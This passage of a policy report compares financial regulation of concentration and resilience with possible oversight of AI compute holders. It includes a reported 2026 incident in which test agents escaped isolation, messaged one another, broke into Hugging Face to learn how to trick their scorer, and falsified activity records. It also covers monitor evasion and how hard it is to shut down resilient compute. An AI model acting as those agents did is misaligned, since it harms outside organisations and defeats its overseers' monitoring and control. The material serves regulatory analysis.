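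The shared cause removes most of this advantage. It accounts for nearly all the risk left in the ten-holder market, so dividing the market among twenty or fifty companies would barely reduce that risk. An overseer who halved the chance of a shared failure would cut the ten-holder market's risk from 0.5% to about 0.25%. The same change would cut the four-holder market's risk only from 2.6% to 2.3%, because most of that risk comes from the largest company. Checking for shared flaws can therefore remove a larger share of the risk in a less concentrated market.

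### When one compromised holder is enough

The comparison reverses if a single failure can cause a disaster. Suppose every holder stores a copy of a model that could help a criminal group build a biological weapon. A thief needs to break into only one holder to steal it. If each holder has a 2% chance of being broken into, the chance that at least one is broken into is about 8% with four holders and 18% with ten.

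Ten holders would be as safe as four only if each had a break-in chance of about 0.8%, two-fifths of the chance at each of the four larger companies. They would have to achieve this with smaller security budgets.

An intruder or an AI system that wants computing power may need more than a small holder has. If it needs 20% of the world's compute, it could get that in the four-holder market by breaking into any one of the three largest companies, and the chance that at least one of them is broken into is about 5.9%. In the ten-holder market it would have to control two companies at once. The chance that at least two are broken into is about 1.6%, which includes cases where the intruders are different. Having more holders therefore reduces this risk, but it increases the risk that someone steals a copy of one model.

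Halving the failure rate cuts the chance of at least one break-in from about 8% to 4% with four holders, and from 18% to just under 10% with ten. This is a strong argument for starting with oversight, because a government can begin before it has decided which harm it fears most, while a decision to break up the largest holders would depend on which harm that is.

### What could upset these results

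The model's least realistic assumption is probably that large and small holders have the same failure rate, since a smaller company may be unable to afford a large security team. If each of the ten holders had a 4% failure rate, the average loss would double to 4% and the chance of at least one break-in would rise to about 34%. The chance of losing at least 40% of compute would still be about 0.04%, well below the four-holder figure.

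More holders would also leave an overseer with fewer inspectors for each. With 120 inspectors, it could assign 30 to each of four holders but only 12 to each of ten. However, the largest holder may attract the most capable attackers, which would raise its failure rate despite its larger security team.

The model also treats failures in the same year as simultaneous. Two month-long outages that start at random times in a year have about a one-in-six chance of overlapping. Accounting for this would make little difference to the four-holder result, which depends mainly on one company, but it would make the ten-holder market even safer against outages. Timing does not matter for theft, because no one can undo it.

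Finally, real failures are usually partial, like the one at Google's London site. A large company whose sites are truly independent could behave more like several small holders than one large one, except when its leaders misuse the machines.

### How banking regulators charge for size

Both cloud regimes manage concentration without charging anyone for it. Designated providers pay fees that cover only the cost of oversight, and a bank pays no penalty for choosing the provider that most other banks already use.

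Regulators require all banks to hold some capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses. They require more from global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), the largest banks, whose failure could damage the world economy. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of central banks, finance ministries and supervisors, publishes a list of G-SIBs every November.

The extra requirement, called the G-SIB surcharge, depends on a score that gives equal weight to a bank's size, its cross-border business, its links with other financial firms, its complexity and how hard it would be to replace (Migueis and Peirce, 2025, *Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk*). For each measure, regulators divide the bank's amount by the total for the world's largest banks and multiply by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the total on every measure would score 300.

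The table combines these scores with the 2026 list from Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026). Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more.

| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
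| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | None |

Regulators try to keep the top capital buffer band empty to discourage banks from growing into it. *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel, 2026) reports that the bank rose from the 1.5% band to the 2% band in November. For a bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that step would require €5 billion more capital.

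The surcharge makes a large bank less likely to fail, much as security duties would for a compute holder. It also gives the bank a reason to become less important, and only this second effect reduces concentration.

### Planning for the failure of the company itself

G-SIBs must also plan for their own failure and hold debt that can absorb losses in a crisis, according to the FSB announcement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *FSB Publishes 2025 G-SIB List* (2025). The resolution plan, often called a living will, sets out how the authorities could close or reorganise a failing bank while its essential services continue. Unlike an exit plan, which helps one customer leave, it deals with the whole company.

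In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation review such plans, including those of some banks that are not G-SIBs. In September 2026, they published comments on 15 plans (Federal Reserve, *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations*, 2026). According to *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* (Sanneh, 2026), they doubted whether the American Express plan was feasible but identified no formal deficiencies in any of the 15.

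Governments may still set aside a resolution plan in a crisis. When Credit Suisse nearly collapsed in 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take it over instead of carrying out its resolution plan. The takeover kept Credit Suisse's services running, but it merged two global systemically important banks into a larger one.

A compute holder could have a similar plan for bankruptcy, or for a court order that removed its leaders. The plan would name the companies that own the chips, the engineers needed to run them and an outside operator who could take over the administrator accounts. The operator could then keep customers' models running while investigators examined the rest. Without a plan, a government might have to choose between leaving leaders under suspicion in control and selling the clusters quickly to a rival that already had a large share of compute.

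### Did the surcharge make banks less important?

*Does regulation only bite the less profitable?* (Goel, Lewrick and Mathur, 2024) found that the less profitable global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) reduced their systemic importance after they began to plan for a capital surcharge, while the more profitable ones kept expanding. The study covered more than 80 large banks from 21 countries and compared G-SIBs with similar banks that faced no surcharge, before and after the planning began.

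Business shifted from the first group to the second. By the end of the study, higher profitability had added an estimated 4.6 percentage points to the stronger group's share of the global market. The systemic risk of the more profitable G-SIBs also rose more during the COVID-19 crisis, which suggests that some of their profit came from taking risks that rarely materialise.

Violon, Durant and Toader found that G-SIBs expanded their balance sheets more slowly after designation, with no harmful effect on lending. G-SIBs could still borrow more cheaply than other banks, perhaps because investors continued to expect governments to rescue them.

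Migueis and Peirce, who work at the Federal Reserve, looked for slower growth among banks close to the threshold for a higher surcharge. They found it in a few activities, such as holdings of securities for trading, but not in banks' overall scores. Most of the activities counted in the score grew faster than the world economy between 2013 and 2021. Their test may understate the effect because a bank in the middle of a surcharge band might also hold back. Their American sample also had only eight banks.

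Some apparent reductions were temporary. Banks report most of their figures as of the end of the business year, so they can shrink in December and grow again in January. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) examines quarterly data from 70 banks between 2010 and 2022. It finds that after the surcharge was introduced, banks just below a higher band began to make larger year-end cuts than their peers. The paper estimates that the surcharge caused about €30 trillion of year-end cuts in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other prices. That was nearly half of the total year-end fall and 3% to 5% of the world market.

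The surcharge made large banks safer by requiring them to hold more capital. The evidence that it made banking less concentrated is much weaker. This is a discouraging precedent for a charge on large compute holders, because companies such as Google and Microsoft are very profitable and would probably pay the charge and keep building.

### Duties that rise with size

A compute regulator could instead make security duties stricter as a holder's share grows. The bands below are illustrative, and each adds to the duties of the one before.

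| Share of frontier compute | Added duties |
|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | A second person's approval for any command that affects several sites, and a simulated attack every year |
| 10% to 20% | No login or update system that reaches more than 5% of the world's frontier compute |
| Above 20% | Permanent inspectors, unannounced tests, and copies of job records that the company cannot alter |

Suppose the duties made each company's chance of failure inversely proportional to its size. The 10% holder in the model would still have a 2% chance of failure, but the 40% holder would have only a 0.5% chance. The average loss would drop from 2% to 0.8%, and the chance of losing at least 40% would drop from 2.1% to about 0.5%. Nobody knows whether extra duties could make the largest company a quarter as likely to fail as the smallest, but regulators could aim for that without forcing anyone to sell chips.

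Like banks that cut their derivatives at year-end, a company could lower its reported share of chips for a few days around the reporting date. Chips are harder to move than derivatives, but the company could transfer them on paper to a partner. The regulator should therefore use an average over the year and count chips that the company still controls, whoever owns them. A duty that rose gradually with share would also give companies less reason to stop just below a threshold than one that jumped at 10% or 20%.

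The regulator would also have to choose between measuring a company's share of compute and its total compute. American banks calculate a second score that does not depend on world totals, so economic growth alone can raise it. *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (Campbell, Flowers and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a lobby group for large banks, objects that surcharges have risen for this reason without any increase in systemic importance. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed updating the formula and adjusting it each year. The proposal would reduce the largest banks' capital requirements by 3.8%, according to Federal Reserve figures cited by KPMG. The banks have pressed for further cuts, and Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reported in December that they expected the final version soon.

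The same problem would appear much faster in compute, so the regulator would have to keep raising any fixed threshold. A company's share of the world's compute is the better measure of the risk from losing its capacity, but it can miss a growing risk of misuse by intruders. If the world's supply tripled every year, after two years a company with a constant share would have nine times as much compute for intruders to misuse.

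A developer's size is a poor guide to the danger of theft. A developer with 1% of the world's compute may hold a model as dangerous as any at Google, and a thief would prefer the one with weaker security. The basic protection for a model's weights should therefore depend on what the model can do, and size-based duties should be added on top. Otherwise, the rules could push developers towards small holders with lighter duties. Similarly, in banking, Favara, Ivanov and Rezende found in 2021 that G-SIBs lent less to companies after the surcharge, but that those companies borrowed from other banks instead.

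### Separating clusters inside one company

Requiring holders to separate their clusters could provide much of the benefit of smaller companies without changing who owns the chips. Suppose each of the model's four holders divides its compute into clusters of 10%, and the separation works perfectly. Each company still has a 2% chance of a failure each year, but the failure now affects only one cluster.

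The average loss falls from 2% to 0.8%. The market loses 40% only if all four companies have a failure in the same year, which has a chance of about one in six million. The chance of at least one break-in stays at 8%, compared with 18% for ten companies. This assumes that separation does not give an attacker extra ways in. If each cluster had its own 2% chance of failure, the result would be the same as for ten companies.

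Perfect separation is unrealistic, because some failures will still spread through shared software, shared staff or an order from company leadership. If half of all failures still affected the whole company, the chance of losing at least 40% would be about 1%, roughly the same as if every holder's failure rate were halved. The overseer would need to test the barriers regularly, since Microsoft's barriers failed in its November outage.

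Companies would object to the cost, because separate clusters need their own administrators, schedulers and spare equipment. A developer may also want to connect several sites for one large training run. The regulator could allow temporary connections if the company set an end date and kept the administrator accounts separate. It would also have to watch for companies that made these connections permanent by repeatedly renewing them.

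### Limits on share

The most direct way to lower concentration is to limit how much frontier compute one company may hold. In the four-holder market, a 25% limit would leave each company with exactly a quarter. The chance of losing at least 40% would fall from 2.1% to about 0.2%, because two companies would have to fail. But the chance of losing at least a quarter would rise from 4% to about 8%, because any single failure would be that large. The number of companies an attacker could target would stay the same. Whether the limit helps depends on how much compute the world can lose without serious harm.

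A limit would also be awkward to enforce. A company with 4.8 million of the world's 20 million chips has a 24% share. If its rivals retired a million old chips, its share would rise to just over 25% even though it had bought no chips. A sudden order to sell could interrupt customers' work or send the chips to a buyer with worse security.

A government could reduce these problems by applying the limit only to new purchases and mergers. A company above 25% would then have to wait for the rest of the market to grow before buying more. In a market that tripled every year, a company with 40% that bought nothing would fall to about 13% within a year. It would also lose much of its ability to compete, so it would have a strong reason to fight the rule in court or rent chips through other companies.

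## Where the comparison with finance fails

### An attack that began in a research cluster

The financial regimes protect the services that customers buy. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions on a computer, such as running programs or searching the web. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, while OpenAI's own products kept running normally.

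OpenAI was testing how well the agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. It meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions through a software service that many research jobs shared. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's accounts.

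| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a message for others in the shared service | None that OpenAI describes |
| Late May | They exchanged messages and reached the internet | A team noticed, but the leaders of the July response did not grasp what the messages meant |
| 27 June | Their activity set off a security alert | Staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
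| 4 July | They overloaded the shared service, which went down | Staff closed the weaknesses they had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | They found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | None until 19 July |
| 19 July | They gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | After a security alert, staff began stopping the tests |

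Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack while working at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

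The damage was limited. OpenAI said in its technical report that the agents had run programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code.

### Would a resilience overseer have looked there?

UK oversight covers only a provider's systemic services to finance, according to The National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). OpenAI was not a designated provider. Even if the Treasury had designated it because banks relied heavily on its models, OpenAI would probably not have had to report the attack, which did not affect its customer data or the availability of its products. The research cluster would also not have been on the company's map of dependencies if no bank's service ran on it.

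The same duties could have helped if they had covered research. A map would have shown that many research jobs used one shared login for the same software service. A simulated attack starting with an agent's permissions might have revealed a way out. However, the agents used previously unknown flaws, which human testers could also have missed.

An inspector might have had the best chance, by asking which jobs OpenAI monitored. The company had automated monitors that read its models' reasoning during many training runs, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because the company made it with hindsight and has improved its monitoring since the break-in.

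Inspectors would also need records they could trust. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the activity records in their sample. The trials were all small, and the investigators saw no successful changes to records the system had already stored. Even so, the trials strengthen the case for copying job records to storage that a holder's AI systems cannot alter. The investigators used AI models to help read the records, but in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk described those models as "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. A compute overseer that relied on AI to read millions of records would need people to check a sample.

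Access controls explain only part of the failure. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat and to contact other agents became more common during one of the model's training runs, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. An inspector who checked only accounts and software updates would not find this. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In an earlier review of four companies, including Google and Meta, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A compute overseer would therefore need either its own experts on model behaviour or a partner such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

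Financial law would still have improved the investigation in an important way. A Lead Overseer would have chosen the period and the questions, and OpenAI would have faced penalties for withholding documents. Instead, OpenAI set the scope of the outside inquiry, which focused on a single week and left out both the earlier warning signs and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. Within those limits, the investigators had good access, including to more than a thousand complete records, and said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

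### When the safe response is to stop

OpenAI stopped some of its own work after the attack. It first stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before restarting it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

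OpenAI was also responding to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at cyber-attacks to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and that the company had never before paused development over safety.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

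An overseer who judged the research clusters only by continuity would have counted these pauses as failures, since two weeks is 84 times as long as a four-hour limit on disruption. The same overseer might have praised OpenAI's recovery in early July, when the shared service went down late on the 4th and testing resumed on the 7th. But staff restarted the tests before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing, and by the next day the agents had found another route to the internet.

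### Can resilient compute still be switched off?

Some measures that protect compute against outages also make it harder to shut down. Suppose an AI system is misusing 20,000 chips at site A, and the holder's software automatically restarts interrupted jobs at site B within five minutes. Cutting the power at site A would interrupt the system for five minutes at most. To stop it, staff would have to cancel its jobs at every site, revoke its logins and prevent the recovery software from restarting it. If another company held a backup copy, staff would have to check there too.

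The holder can test a shutdown just as it tests a recovery. The overseer could choose a harmless job without warning and time how long staff take to stop every copy. The holder would pass only if the job's logins no longer worked and customers' services kept running throughout. The holder would then have two limits for each cluster, one on how long an outage may last and one on how long an unwanted job may continue after an alert.

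OpenAI's new rules could be a starting point for the second limit. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This total of about an hour would have been soon enough in July, when the agents took nearly three days to go from their first message on the new board to running programs on Hugging Face's servers. Future systems may work faster, and OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown automatic in severe cases.

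False alarms could make such a rule unworkable. If a holder ran 10,000 large jobs a day and its monitor wrongly flagged one in 1,000, staff would have ten false alarms a day, which would take five hours to check at half an hour each. If the monitor wrongly flagged one in 100, checking would take 50 hours a day, and tired staff might start to dismiss alerts. Monitoring also takes substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what the monitored work uses.

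A shutdown control is also a potential single point of failure. An intruder who could use it at every site could cause the outage that continuity rules are meant to prevent. Separate controls for each site would limit that danger but would slow the response when a problem affects all of them.

Most of the financial testing regime still applies despite this difference, because scenario tests, playbooks and joint exercises are as useful for a shutdown as for a recovery. But the overseer would have to change what counts as success. A holder that pauses its own research for safety should face no penalty for the lost hours, though it should still have to protect essential services such as a hospital's AI system.

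### Holders with no customers to lose

Financial supervisors can act on a technology company through the banks that use it. On 31 July 2026, the European Supervisory Authorities set out how financial firms should manage the risks of frontier AI. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026), the statement put no new legal duties on AI developers. It still affects developers because banks must use their contracts to obtain audit rights, incident reports and help with testing.

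A compute regulator could not put pressure on Meta through its customers, because Meta had no outside customers for its compute. Even where such customers exist, they may not be the people at risk. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times. A company that an agent attacks from outside has no contract that would let it demand better monitoring before the attack.

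Suppose a safeguard costs a company $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1%. An incident would cost the company $500 million and outsiders $10 billion. The safeguard would save the company an average of $5 million a year, which is less than it costs, but it would save society as a whole $105 million a year. Millions of outsiders could not bargain with the company the way a bank can bargain with its provider over a risk the bank bears itself.

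The risk of lawsuits, reputational damage and new laws after an incident can keep large AI companies careful even without pressure from customers, but only if the public learns of the incident. OpenAI's pauses show that this risk has some effect. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of Congress from Virginia, told The Indian Express that because companies report such incidents voluntarily, he could not be sure whether the attack was unprecedented.

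If legislators gave a compute regulator direct power over holders of compute, a holder without customers would in one respect be easier to regulate than a cloud company. Disconnecting one of Meta's research clusters would interrupt nobody else's service, so a threat to do it would be more believable than a threat to order banks to leave Amazon. The regulator could obtain information and inspect sites as financial regulators do, but it could not put pressure on such a holder through customers.

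### No central bank for chips

Banking has public institutions that limit the damage when prevention fails. Deposit insurance repays savers if their bank fails, so they have less reason to rush to withdraw their money. Resolution authorities can take control of a failing bank and keep its essential services going. A central bank can create money and lend it the same day to a sound bank that is short of cash, but nobody can create 100,000 AI chips in a day.

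A central bank can lend to a bank whose incoming payments are stuck in an outage, which helps prevent a technical fault from becoming a financial crisis, but it cannot repair Google's generators or make Revolut's cards work. The financial regimes therefore rely on prevention and recovery to deal with the outage itself, and that part of the model also applies to AI compute. However, compute has no equivalent of central bank lending to keep one company's trouble from spreading to others.

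Reserve capacity could provide some of that layer. Guaranteed access to reserve chips might also work like deposit insurance, giving developers who trusted the guarantee less reason to rush to rent spare chips at the first sign of trouble. They would trust it only if the reserve could serve several of them at once, which would be expensive.

CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that hackers stole around €100 million from the French lender Crédit Mutuel Arkéa. A bank can replace stolen money from its own capital or an insurance payment, but no payment can make a stolen AI model secret again. A compute overseer should therefore put more of its effort into preventing break-ins than a financial overseer would.

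### Annual plans and new models every few months

The EU's overseers plan their work on each provider a year at a time, while leading AI developers release new frontier models every few months. A developer that released one every three months would release four during a single annual plan, at least one more while it waited for a recommendation and prepared its reply, and eight during a repair that took two years.

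The July attack developed at a similar speed. The break-in at Hugging Face on 11 July came 60 days after the first message in the shared service on 12 May. A provider that received a recommendation on 12 May could have waited until the day of the break-in to answer it.

Financial supervisors also see threats changing quickly. Francesco Mazzaferro of the European Systemic Risk Board told the Paris conference in December that new cyber problems appeared every week. At the same event, Giuseppe Siani of the Bank of Italy said that regulators were focusing more on resilience than on risk, according to CNA. That focus is a good reply to the objection about pace, because a test that assumes the login system has failed is useful whatever the cause, and the overseer does not have to predict next year's attack.

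Regulators can also act outside the annual cycle. Under their memorandum, EU and UK overseers could share information in real time during a cyber incident, according to Mondaq's *EU–UK Financial Regulators Collaborate On Oversight Of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2026).

Annual plans suit the parts of compute that change slowly, such as a building's power supply or the way a company divides its administrator accounts. These may stay the same through several generations of models, but the abilities of the company's AI agents will change over that time. A holder that tested its barriers against one generation of agents in January could give a much more capable generation the same permissions in April.

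The overseer could deal with this by requiring a holder to repeat the simulated attack before letting a markedly more capable model use tools inside a large cluster. The test would use the new model's permissions. OpenAI already applies a similar rule to monitoring, with stricter requirements for Astra than for its earlier model GPT‑5.6 Sol. It would be hard to define "markedly more capable" so that a holder could not avoid a test by dividing one large improvement into several small ones.

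### Risks that oversight creates

Oversight could strengthen the largest companies. If the staff and audits needed for compliance cost every company $20 million a year, a company with 5 million chips would pay $4 per chip, and one with 50,000 would pay $400, about 2% of what a chip earns in a year at $2 an hour. Customers might also treat designation as a mark of quality. In a statement accompanying HM Treasury's announcement of its designation, Google said the framework could increase "trust between all parties". Companies may welcome oversight because they value resilience, but they may also expect it to help them win customers.

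The regulators reply that designation is not approval. The FCA states that it "is not the same as authorisation", and the regulators will periodically review whether each company still meets the criteria. This is clear enough for a bank's legal department, but it does less to change how a busy buyer or an investor sees the list, and it does not reduce a smaller provider's costs. Duties that rise with size would help more with costs, provided that every company holding a dangerous model had to protect it properly.

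Investors may also conclude that a government would not let a designated company fail. They could then lend to it at lower rates than to its rivals, as they do with the largest banks, and the company might use the money to buy still more chips. The FCA's statement does not promise a rescue. Keeping the list of designated companies secret would do little to stop investors from expecting one, because they already know which companies are important. A government could do more by requiring a resolution plan like those of large banks, with shareholders bearing the losses.

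A false sense of security is harder to prevent. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment that the company had tested. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times. Someone who knew only that outside experts had examined the company might have thought it safer than the experts did. A compute overseer could reduce this risk by publishing what it examined, what it left out and how many repairs it checked itself.

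Finally, the overseer's files could help an attacker. A list of dangerous accounts and unrepaired flaws at every large holder would be even more useful to spies than a register of compute contracts. Sharing the files increases the danger, because each authority that holds them can be broken into. Six authorities signed the memorandum between the EU and the UK, and if each had an independent 1% chance a year of a serious break-in, the chance of at least one would be nearly 6%.

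Destroying the files or never collecting them would protect the holders from spies but leave shared flaws in place. The overseer could instead keep detailed findings on the holder's premises, store only a summary centrally, and delete each entry once it has checked the repair.

Some flaws also need a quick warning. While testing its defences during the September pause, OpenAI found one in Brotli, a program that compresses data for many websites. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them about the flaw. An overseer who learned of such a flaw at one holder would best protect the others by warning them within days, before many people had access to the file.

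### Which duties fit which failures

In the table, "carries over" means a compute regulator could use the financial duty with minor changes. "Redesign" means the duty could help only if the regulator changed what it covered or what counted as success.

| Duty | Outage | Intrusion | Misuse by insiders or the owner | AI system acting against instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | Carries over, with developers in place of banks | Redesign: count the compute and models a company holds | Redesign: include holders without customers | Redesign: include holders without customers |
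| Inspection | Carries over | Carries over, if it includes research clusters | Redesign: compare chips, electricity use and job records | Redesign: add experts on model behaviour |
| Enforcement | Redesign: bind the holder directly | Redesign: order it to close unsafe accounts | Redesign: penalties that do not depend on customers | Redesign: order it to isolate a system |
| Testing | Carries over | Carries over, with more frequent simulated attacks | Redesign: plant unauthorised jobs | Redesign: test detection and shutdown |
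| Incident reporting | Carries over, with a fixed deadline | Redesign: include near misses | Redesign: protect employees who report | Redesign: include internal tests and research |
| Exit planning | Redesign: add reserve chips | Does not help once a thief has copied a model | Does not help if the owner is the only user | Does not help, and automatic restarts could make it worse |
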